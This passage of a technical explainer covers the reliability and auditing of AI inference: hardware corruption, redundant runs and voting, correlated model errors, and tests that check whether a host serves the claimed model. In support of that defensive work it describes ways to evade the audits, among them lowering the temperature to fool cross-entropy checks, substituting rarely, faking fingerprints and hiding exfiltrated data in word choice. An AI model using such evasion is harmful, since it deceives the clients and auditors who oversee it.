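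At the rate in Meta's training run, an insurer using eight GPUs would see one incident about every 50 years. But this average includes only the incidents that Meta noticed. It also doesn't reflect that most customers would never see a fault, while those whose requests go to a defective chip could see several.

Values corrupted by hardware defects usually look normal. Tung, Huang and colleagues simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). Only about 1% of the resulting silent corruptions produced infinity or "not a number", which software can easily flag. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip events changed just one bit, so experiments that flip single bits, such as the one by Chai and colleagues, reproduce only some of these errors.

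Companies also test their chips directly. One of Meta's tools tests every machine during maintenance, once every 45 to 60 days. Another runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. Meta (2022) reports that the short tests found 70% of corruptions within 15 days, while the maintenance tests took about six months to find the same share. Only the maintenance tests found the remaining 30%. A defective chip can therefore give wrong answers for weeks or months before a test finds it, whereas a duplicate run can catch the first wrong answer.

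These tests depend on exact comparison, but *Silent data corruption meets stochastic software* (2026) points out that random sampling makes this impossible. To compare runs exactly, a provider must therefore fix the sampling seed and use a repeatable serving mode.

Full triplication needs three times the hardware, but partial protection can need much less. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) describes a method that triples only the weights with the most influence on the output, which adds about 1% to the model's size. Choosing the largest weights instead added 16 to 21%. Either way, the copies protect only stored weights and would not reveal a chip that multiplies them incorrectly.

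### Comparing meanings instead of bits

A lockstep comparator treats any difference in bits as a fault. This is too strict for neural networks running on different chips, because rounding alone can change their outputs, and for copies that engineers make different on purpose. In these cases, the comparator should instead check whether the outputs mean the same thing.

For a car's camera system, that means checking whether both copies found the same object in nearly the same place. Engineers usually measure how well two boxes match by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. Suppose each copy draws a 100-by-100-pixel box around a pedestrian, but one box is five pixels further to the right. The boxes share 9,500 pixels and together cover 10,500, for a score of 0.90. If the system requires at least 0.5, it treats the boxes as the same pedestrian.

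*Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities*, presented in 2024, gets diversity from a single model by giving each copy a slightly altered version of the same image and comparing the results. The alteration should not change which objects are visible, but it changes the numbers that the chip processes. A defect that affects the same operation in every copy is then less likely to produce the same wrong result in each. The method can also catch some of the model's own errors, such as when it misses a pedestrian in the original image but detects the same person in a mirrored one.

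*GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024) describes software that runs the object detector YOLOv4 two or three times on one GPU. The software offers 17 alterations, including mirroring the image, adding noise, shifting it by five pixels and rotating it by 0.8 degrees. It reverses any change of position, then combines the detections by voting, averaging or taking the maximum. To test the method, a user can inject a fault into one copy or into the same operation in all of them. Running every copy on one GPU saves money, but if that GPU stops working, all the copies stop.

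Other designs use different sensors. Glare that blinds a camera, for example, may not affect LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes a monitor for a system that detects objects separately with each of these sensors. The researchers tested the monitor on a model car in a laboratory.

The insurer can easily compare meanings if the model returns only a label. If the model also explains its decision, two copies might express the same reason as "the photographs show older damage" and "the dent predates the accident". A program that compares characters would report a mismatch. The insurer should compare the labels and keep the explanations for the adjuster.

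### Separately written software

Identical copies can all repeat a software bug, such as Anthropic's missing-token bug of 2025. A second implementation that chose the top token by an exact method would have given a different answer. N-version programming applies this idea by having separate teams write programs from the same specification and comparing the results.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of whether such programs fail independently. Working separately, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran every version on one million random test cases.

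The programs were reliable: on average, each failed about 700 times in a million, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. In two of those cases, eight programs failed. Some students had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

Voting still helped considerably. Averaged across all possible groups of three programs, at least two failed together about 37 times in a million, while a single program failed 19 times as often. If the failures had been independent, the figure for groups of three would have been about one in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to use three programs but would have greatly underestimated how often they failed together.

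An insurer that runs the same weights in two serving programs should expect a similar benefit, though the programs may share some code. For example, both may use the chip manufacturer's library for matrix arithmetic, and a bug in that library would affect both.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Two correct implementations of the same model will repeat the model's mistakes. The insurer needs a different model to catch them, and the second model helps less the more often it makes the same mistakes as the first.

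*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to make the same mistakes, as were more accurate models, even those from different companies.

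More recent models also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. The models made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. On a set of 300 pairs about safety, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, below the models' average of 71%.

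Researchers often express such results as a number of effective votes. If *n* models have an average error correlation of *ρ*, then

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Each model counts as a full vote when *ρ* = 0, and all the models together count as one vote when *ρ* = 1. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain, but it does not predict how accurate the majority will be.

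In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions, and the best single model on 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

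Some of these shared errors may not be real mistakes. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included questions on which people disagreed. Kohli found that question difficulty explained little of the gap between the panel and independent voters. Still, errors in any test's answer key make good models appear to fail together. This matters most for very accurate models, because they have few other errors.

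Models also tend to make the same errors in more specialised work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

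*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that a model tends to repeat its systematic mistakes whatever the seed, so comparing its runs can miss them. With an error correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth only 2.6 independent votes. In the paper's tests, telling the model to use a different strategy in each attempt did not reduce the correlation.

Choosing models that differ from each other may help more. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how different 38 models were by compressing pairs of their answers, since texts with similar patterns compress better together. The most different pairs of models shared about half as many wrong answers, beyond the number expected by chance, as the most similar pairs. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing such pairs makes a vote more accurate.

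A more diverse panel of models can also be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight models to six leading ones, which raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok had reached 93.3%.

A second model is therefore often more useful for flagging doubtful answers than for voting on the right one. In Kohli's test, unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, while the majority was right on only about 63% of the other questions. If the insurer's two models disagree about a claim, that is a good reason to have a person look at it. Agreement makes the label more likely to be right, but far from certain.

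### Classifiers that can decline to answer

A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, can also withhold its answer when this kind of doubt arises. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) describes nine designs that do this and tests seven. Some check whether the input looks unusual or whether the classifier's confidence is too low. Others use several classifiers and take a vote, try each in turn until one is confident enough (recovery blocks), or train another classifier to combine their answers (stacking).

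The results below are for a random forest, a common type of classifier, with checks on its inputs and its confidence. The tests included kinds of attack or fault that were not in the training data.

| Task | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after | Answers withheld | Share of withheld answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting network attacks | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 44% |
| Detecting faults in metro trains | 12.6% | Almost 0% | 12.6% | 99% |
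| Detecting software errors | 6.2% | 1.4% | 9.2% | 52% |

On the metro data, the checks withheld almost every wrong answer and hardly any correct ones. On the network data, they withheld four-fifths of the wrong answers, but more than half of the answers they withheld were correct. An insurer with results like those on the network data would have to pay adjusters to review many claims that the model had labelled correctly.

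Overall, voting left the fewest wrong answers. It also rejected at least 82% of the unfamiliar attacks and faults, but on two of the three image tests it rejected only 25% and 37% of altered images. Stacking sometimes improved accuracy, but on the attack and fault data it never rejected an unfamiliar input. The simple confidence check was useless for decision trees, whose confidence scores were always 100%.

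These classifiers also shared errors. Averaged over the three tasks, one based on a decision tree was wrong on 10.4% of inputs and one based on logistic regression on 8.4%. Both were wrong on about 6% of inputs, compared with about 0.9% if their errors had been independent. They used different methods but had learned from the same data.

### When the comparator fails

Every answer passes through the comparator, so a fault there can cancel the benefit of running several copies. Suppose the insurer's three copies fail independently and voting would leave 0.03% of labels wrong. If the comparator outputs a wrong label on 0.1% of claims, the total error rate rises to about 0.13%, slightly more than in the example where a tenth of errors had a common cause.

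Operators soon notice if a comparator raises false alarms, but if it always reports a match, nobody notices until a copy fails. The second fault is therefore more dangerous. Operators can guard against it by regularly feeding the comparator outputs they know are different and checking that it raises an alarm.

The best protection is to keep the comparator simple. If each of three copies returns one of three labels, or a fourth value for a missing or unreadable answer, only 64 combinations are possible, and the insurer can test them all. Critical systems can also use three voters, each of which passes its result to a separate copy of the next stage. Eventually, though, something must combine the results into a single action.

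Using a language model to compare long answers adds another source of shared error. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. If the judge has learned the same false rule about insurance as the two models it is comparing, it will approve their shared error.

### What to do when the copies disagree

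When two copies disagree, the insurer can safely send the claim to an adjuster. Two copies that are each independently wrong on 1% of claims would disagree on about 2%, or 2,000 of the insurer's 100,000 claims. Without a repeatable serving mode, rounding differences could add a few hundred more disagreements. The insurer needs enough adjusters to review these claims, or the adjusters will start to approve them without looking.

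The provider should also rerun the claim on another machine to look for the cause. If the same machine keeps giving the odd answer, the provider should take it out of service. If the answers instead differ by serving program, the likely cause is a bug.

Khokhar and colleagues point out that a train can usually stop when a component fails, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Systems without a safe default need enough redundancy to keep working. With three copies, the system can follow the majority, exclude the faulty copy and continue with the other two. If those later disagree, there is no majority, and the system needs another fallback, such as a self-test that identifies the faulty copy or a simpler backup program. For numerical outputs, the system can take the middle value. If three copies calculate steering angles of 2.0, 2.1 and 9.7 degrees, it uses 2.1.

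Designers must decide in advance which mistake would do less harm, in case neither the copies nor a backup can settle a disagreement in time. For example, an insurer that uses a model to approve roadside assistance cannot leave a driver on a motorway at night until an adjuster starts work. If the copies disagree, the insurer should send the tow truck, because an unnecessary trip does far less harm than leaving someone in danger.

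## How can a re-run show that a provider used the wrong model or settings?

Comparing a provider's copies of a model catches accidental errors but not cheating, because a dishonest provider controls all the copies. To catch cheating, an auditor has to check the provider's replies against a reference implementation that the provider does not control, allowing for small rounding differences. This check is easiest for an auditor who has the weights and knows the sampling seed, and hardest for a client who sees only text.

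### Scoring each token with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, relies on the sampling seed. An auditor who knows the seed can recreate exactly the noise that the server added to each token's logit before picking the token with the highest total. Any remaining disagreement between the re-run and the server's output must come from the logits or the settings.

The insurer would choose a seed for each request, and the provider would return its usual reply with nothing added. The auditor then checks the reply as follows:

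1. It feeds the claim and the finished reply to the reference implementation in a single pass, which gives the logits at every position. This is usually three to five times as fast as generating the reply.
2. At each position, it recreates the noise, applies the agreed top-k and top-p limits, and finds the token *a* that it would have picked.
3. It subtracts the total for the provider's token *b* from the total for its own: score = (ℓₐ + *T* · *z*ₐ) − (ℓ_b + *T* · *z*_b).
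4. It caps very large scores, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold.

The score is zero when the two tokens match. If the auditor's top-k or top-p limits exclude the provider's token, the score is infinite until the auditor caps it.

Suppose the insurer asks for a label and a two-word reason at temperature 1, and the provider returns "pay", "small", "scratch". The auditor gets these totals of logit and noise:

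| Auditor's token | Its total | Provider's token | Its total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pay" | 2.0 + 0.6 = 2.60 | "pay" | 2.60 | 0 |
| "minor" | 3.10 + 0.42 = 3.52 | "small" | 2.90 + 0.59 = 3.49 | 0.03 |
| "dent" | 4.1 + 0.3 = 4.40 | "scratch" | 2.2 + 0.6 = 2.80 | 1.60 |

Rounding could easily explain the second token. The third token, which the auditor scores as a continuation of the provider's "small", has a suspicious gap of 1.60. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B honestly, fewer than one token in 1,000 had a finite gap that large, while with four-bit weights more than one in 1,000 did. Since such gaps occur in both cases, a single one proves little. This reply's average of 0.54 is also far too noisy to use, so the auditor would combine the scores from many claims.

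To set the threshold, the auditor needs a calibration set, a large number of replies generated on trusted machines with the agreed settings. It scores these the same way and chooses a threshold that only, say, 1% of honest batches exceed. If the contract lets the provider use several types of GPU, the calibration set should include all of them. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest a simpler method, in which the auditor makes one small change to the reference implementation, such as using a slightly less precise number format, and tolerates any provider whose scores are no worse than the altered version's.

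The auditor can run these checks on ordinary claims after the provider has answered them. The provider can't behave well only during tests, because it doesn't know which replies the auditor will check.

### What Token-DiFR can detect

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They ran each model in nine configurations, using 2,000 prompts per configuration and replies of up to 512 tokens. The reference configuration used an H200 GPU. Four others were legitimate variations that used A100 GPUs, split the model across four GPUs, or ran different serving software. The remaining four each had one thing wrong: four-bit weights, an eight-bit cache of values from earlier tokens, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed.

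The paper reports that more than 98% of tokens match in honest runs. The two smaller models matched on about 99% of tokens in every honest configuration, but Qwen3-30B-A3B fell below that figure, to 97% in one set-up with an A100 and 95% with different serving software.

Most tokens also match when the provider cheats, so the auditor has to rely on the few that differ. With four-bit weights, 92 to 93% of tokens matched the auditor's. Even with the wrong seed, 76 to 85% matched, because many tokens are nearly certain to be chosen whatever the sampling noise. For Llama, the auditor's top-k and top-p limits ruled out 0.04% of the provider's tokens in an honest run and 0.92% with four-bit weights.

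The table shows how well the average score separated honest batches from altered ones for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. Each figure is an AUC, the chance that an altered batch scores higher than an honest one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

| Tokens in batch | Wrong seed | Four-bit weights | Eight-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
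| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

An auditor who accuses a provider needs a low rate of false alarms, which makes the test harder. If only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms count, the figure for four-bit weights at 300 tokens drops to 0.977, and it takes about 1,000 tokens to reach 1.000. The insurer's labels are single tokens, so the auditor would need to pool about 1,000 claims, or possibly more if the model is nearly certain of most labels.

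Small changes are hard to detect when the honest runs come from different types of GPU. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest run on an A100 had an average score of 0.02, the same as a run on the H200 with the eight-bit cache. The run at the wrong temperature averaged less than 0.01. An auditor who has to accept the A100 run as honest would need a great deal of text to reliably reject the eight-bit and wrong-temperature runs by their averages. When the provider and auditor used the same type and number of GPUs and the same software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every change in the test. This is another reason for the insurer to specify the hardware in its contract.

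Karvonen and colleagues left one honest configuration out of their main results for this model because its outputs disagreed so much with the re-run. It used the same weights and settings with different serving software, yet its gaps were about as large as those from the eight-bit cache. They argue that the client must decide whether such a difference is acceptable noise or a departure from the contract.

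How the auditor combines the scores also matters. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues simulated a software bug that picked one of the two most likely tokens at random 1% of the time. Averaging the scores did not reveal this bug in Qwen3-30B-A3B, because thousands of good tokens outnumbered the few bad ones. When the researchers counted only the most extreme 0.01% of scores, they detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. An auditor can calculate both statistics from the same data with little computation.

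### Why the seed matters

Without a seed, the auditor can still measure how unlikely the provider's tokens are under the reference model. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the reference model gives each token. Cross-entropy can require five to ten times as many samples to detect changes such as quantization, but it detected the wrong temperature in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the average Token-DiFR score missed.

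A dishonest provider can fool a cross-entropy check by lowering the temperature. A quantized model tends to produce slightly more surprising text, and a lower temperature makes text less surprising. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a four-bit model from 1.0 to 0.89, its average cross-entropy returned to the honest level. Detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance, because many different texts have the same average surprise. Token-DiFR still worked, because a known seed leaves only one likely token at most positions. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) examines how the same restriction limits the amount of stolen data a compromised server could hide in its choice of words.

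The provider has to cooperate by accepting seeds and using a sampling method the auditor can reproduce. vLLM already accepts a seed with each request, and its code is public. Many providers speed up their servers with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens that the large model accepts or replaces. The auditor would then need a record of whether each drafted token was accepted or replaced, and Karvonen and colleagues have not tested this.

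At temperature zero there is no noise, so the auditor needs no seed and no cooperation. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores were close to those of the full 16-bit model, and Silicon Flow's matched the eight-bit version that it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. The differences at Cerebras and DeepInfra had an innocent explanation, because both used an older prompt template with an older system prompt. A cheating provider could run the right model only for requests at temperature zero, so the insurer should also check claims at the temperature it normally uses.

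### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

Two different models often pick the same token, so comparing activations reveals much more than comparing tokens. Activations are the values each layer produces at each token, typically a list of at least 4,096. Even when a quantized model picks the right token, its activations are slightly off. Sending a full list would take about eight kilobytes per token in a 16-bit format, so the provider sends a compressed version, called a fingerprint, with the reply. The auditor runs the reply through the reference model and compares the resulting fingerprint with the provider's.

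*TOPLOC* (2025) does this with the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. The provider encodes their positions and values as a polynomial, which takes less than a thousandth of the space of the raw activations. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC misses small changes such as quantization when it uses its single fixed threshold for all models. The fingerprints seem to contain enough information to detect such changes, because a classifier trained on them separately for each model detected four-bit weights from only a few tokens.

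Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations with a random projection instead. The provider and auditor use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix *P*, which turns the thousands of activations *a* into a fingerprint of a few numbers, *f* = *Pa*. The auditor calculates its own fingerprint, *f*′, and measures the distance ‖*f* − *f*′‖. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so activations that are far apart usually have fingerprints that are far apart. With four-bit weights, two tokens were enough for an AUC above 0.999, compared with about 300 for Token-DiFR.

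The cost depends on how small a change the auditor wants to detect and how well the hardware matches. These are the bytes per token needed to detect an eight-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999 and at most 1% false alarms:

| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, both sides on H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both sides on H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100 and auditor on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

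The figures can be below one byte per token because the provider sends fingerprints for only some tokens. For a 500-token explanation of a claim, Activation-DiFR would add about 150 bytes if the hardware matches and 3.6 kilobytes if it doesn't.

SVIP, which Sun and colleagues published in 2024, lets the client check the provider without running the large model. A trusted party trains a small model to solve a side task from the activations of one particular language model. The provider has to return processed activations with each reply, and the client checks whether they give the right answer to the side task. A secret built into the task makes it harder for the provider to fake the activations with a cheaper model. But the client has to rely on the small model, which can make mistakes, and on the party that trained it.

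All three methods can show that somebody ran the right model over a text, but not that the model chose the text. Suppose an employee of the provider wants a friend's claim paid, but the insurer's model would label it "investigate". The employee writes "pay" instead, runs the correct model over the claim and that label, and sends the resulting fingerprint. The auditor repeats the calculation and gets a matching fingerprint. Token-DiFR would give "pay" a high score, because the model would have picked "investigate" with the agreed seed.

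Fingerprints remove most of the financial motive for substitution, because a provider has to run the expensive model to produce them and saves nothing by also running a cheap one. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods when the stakes are high.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the use of TOPLOC in training a reasoning model, partly on computers that the organisers did not control. These computers generated text for training and sent fingerprints with it. Validators checked batches up to 100 times faster than the computers had generated them, rewarding valid work and penalising invalid work. They could check only a random sample, because nobody knew in advance which batches they would pick. They checked the data and how the text was sampled separately, because the fingerprints do not cover these.

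### Testing a host through its API alone

Most clients get only text from their provider, without a seed or fingerprint. They can still send the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, and compare the two sets of replies statistically.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) measures the distance between a host's replies and a trusted copy's by counting the positions where two replies to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose that, on average, two replies from the trusted copy agree at 12 of 50 positions, two replies from the host also agree at 12, and a reply from the copy and one from the host agree at only 10. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. To check whether chance could explain this distance, the auditor repeatedly measures the distance between two sets of replies from the trusted copy, and flags the host if its distance is larger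 than, say, 95% of these.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median power (the chance of flagging a model that has changed) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. Clients often have to compare characters instead of tokens. When Gao and colleagues did this, the test always detected a switch to a model from another family, but it detected some switches within the Llama family only about 75% of the time.

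In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 Llama endpoints (a model as offered by one host) from nine companies and flagged 11. Each audit cost a dollar or less. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original as much as a different model would have. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited companies, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says Together had no part in the work. These results are more than two years old, so they don't show how these hosts perform now.

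Sending the same prompt ten times looks unusual, so a dishonest host could recognise the test and switch to the right model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* by sending 100 ordinary user prompts once each. For every prompt, the auditor generates 100 replies with its own copy of the model. It scores these and the host's reply by how far down the model's list of likely tokens their words appear, then finds where the host's reply ranks among the 100. Every rank is equally likely if the host runs the same model, so ranks that bunch together show that it is running something else.

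Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted replies from none to all. Averaged over that range, the test detected four-bit versions of three small models 39 to 64% of the time. It detected hidden prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules 86 to 90% of the time. It detected eight-bit versions of two of the models only about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

Both tests can mistake harmless differences for substitution. When Zhu and colleagues tried Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, the test by Gao and colleagues flagged it in every trial, and the ranking test flagged it in 19% of trials. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rate for Gao and colleagues' test fell to 21%.

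Simpler methods do worse. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish text written by four models from text written by their eight-bit versions. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. Asking a model to identify itself does not help much either. Models gave at most their family name and developer, and a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often changed the answer.

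### Why occasional substitution escapes

A provider might send only a share *ρ* of requests to a cheaper model, which makes the substitution harder to detect. If *P* is the distribution of replies from the right model and *A* is the distribution from the cheaper one, the client's replies follow (1 − *ρ*)*P* + *ρA*, which differs from *P* by *ρ*(*A* − *P*). The test by Gao and colleagues measures a squared distance, so the signal is proportional to *ρ*². At 10% substitution, the signal is a hundredth as strong as at 100%, and the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many replies to detect it.

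Honest hosts also differ in the temperatures they choose, the system prompts they add, and the penalties they apply to discourage repetition, often without documenting any of it. An auditor that allows for all of these settings needs a higher threshold, which makes rare substitution even easier to hide. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adapted the two earlier tests and calibrated them to accept a realistic range of honest settings. With 200 requests, neither test detected any case of 10% substitution.

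API-TAIL looks for individual replies that don't fit. An honest host's settings shift all its replies in a similar way, whereas a substitute model produces a few replies that stand out from the rest. The auditor scores each reply with the claimed model's weights:

*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

If a reply's total surprise is 42, and the expected total under the model is 30 with a standard deviation of 3, then *z* = 4. The auditor first finds the single temperature that brings the batch's scores closest to zero overall, which accounts for most of the effect of the host's settings. It then counts the replies whose *z* is still above 3. To set the limit for this count, the auditor runs the model under 16 to 19 honest configurations.

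The researchers, who work for the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tested 26 endpoints that they classed as honest. They used two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The highest rate of false alarms on any endpoint was 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API fees. The table shows how often it detected substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B:

| Substitute | Length of replies | 5% substituted | 10% | 25% |
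|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Up to 30 tokens | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from the same family | Up to 30 tokens | 23% | 73% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another host | Up to 30 tokens | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | Up to 400 tokens | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | Up to 400 tokens | 0% | 0% | 7% |

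The previous release was the hardest to detect, but it is the same size as the current one, so switching to it would save a provider little on hardware. Providers have more incentive to quantize, which API-TAIL is not designed to catch. Its list of honest configurations includes eight-bit and four-bit weights, and endpoints that openly served four-bit models passed when replies were short. An insurer whose contract requires 16-bit weights would need a method that uses seeds or fingerprints to check for quantization.

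The count misses very rare substitution. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the auditor flags a provider only if more than seven of 200 replies stand out. A provider that substitutes 10% of replies sends about 20 from the wrong model, and enough of them may stand out. At 1% it sends about two, so it will almost certainly pass even if both stand out. The insurer can collect more replies to catch rarer substitution, but the provider can always lower its substitution rate further.

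The list of honest configurations also has to be realistic. When it left out settings that penalise repetition, the test falsely flagged Qwen's own developer in 27% of audits.

### Tests for closed models

Most of these tests need the model's weights. Clients of closed models who suspect a reseller can instead use the developer's official API as the reference. *KBF* (2026) compares the reseller's answers with the official API's on questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where different models are likely to recall different facts. Across 16 endpoints from eight model families, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved money and passed all 16 honest controls.

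Other tests from 2026 try to measure how much a reseller cheats. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) asks models for random outputs, because each model's outputs are skewed in a distinctive way. A small pilot predicts how many requests the audit will need, and the same replies help identify the substitute and estimate what share of traffic goes to it. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates that share and tests its method on 16 models from ten families. *AgentProv* (2026) tests models that act as agents by comparing how often the two services choose each available tool.

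None of these tests can check the developer itself. If Anthropic or OpenAI quietly changed a model, the official API would change too, and the reseller's replies would still match it. A client could compare the official API's replies with earlier ones, but this would show only that something had changed. Resellers may also learn to cheat the tests. Mei and colleagues cite research from 2026 showing that a service can fake another model's fingerprint.

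Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and these probabilities are stronger evidence than text. According to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top 20 in March 2025, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock returned none. A provider can stop returning them to avoid scrutiny.

### Comparing hosts of Kimi K2

Developers of open models have their own reason to check hosts, because users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. In 2025 Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K2, began publishing comparisons of the companies that serve it. The company explained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that performance varied between hosts and that clients could not easily check this.

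The comparison focuses on tool calls, which are a model's requests to run an outside program such as a search. EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, the documentation for a version of the test, describes software that sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and records when the model calls a tool. The software then compares these decisions with those of Moonshot's official service, using an F1 score. The score combines the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made with the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. The test also checks whether each call has the right format. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts reached only 61 to 72% similarity in 2025.

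A low score does not mean that the host has switched models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run the genuine K2 weights on vLLM. In about 4,000 requests, the official service made 1,286 valid tool calls, and the vLLM version made only 218. The engineer found three causes:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often continued the user's text instead.
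- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and the prompt template pasted the list's code into the conversation.
- vLLM rejected tool calls whose identifiers were in a slightly different format from the one it expected.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 and the F1 score reached 83.57%. More than 300 calls were still invalid, many because they requested unavailable tools. The official service prevents this with an extra program that lets the model name only the tools in the current request. A host without this program could therefore run the right weights and still perform worse than the official service.

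*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader test that Moonshot AI released with its Kimi K2.6 model. The test first checks that the host enforces the required temperature and top-p, because Moonshot had traced many user complaints about poor results to wrong sampling settings. It then runs five benchmarks covering text in images, visual reasoning, mathematics, tool calls and programming. The mathematics problems need very long answers, which expose quantization and faults in the cache that short tests miss. The evaluation takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before release, and has promised a public leaderboard.

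This approach works well for honest hosts that want to find their mistakes, but it is weaker against a dishonest host, which could recognise the benchmark questions and send only those to the full model. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it tests, so an independent auditor's results would be more convincing.

If the insurer's own host fails a test like this, the insurer should first ask the host for its exact prompt template, sampling settings and software version, then repeat the test with a reference implementation that uses them. If the difference disappears, the host has a configuration problem. If it remains, the insurer has much stronger reason to suspect that the host is running a different model.

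## Who settles a disagreement between two runs?

Suppose the insurer's provider labels a claim "pay", and the auditor's re-run on the same repeatable setup gives "investigate". One of them has made a mistake or is lying, but the mismatch doesn't show which. A trusted third party could run the whole model again, but a client who knew such a party would have given it the work in the first place.

Refereed delegation settles the dispute with far less computing power. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a protocol in which a client gives the same job to several servers and can identify the right answer if at least one server is honest. The prototype worked on ordinary Windows programs, and other researchers have since adapted the idea to neural networks.
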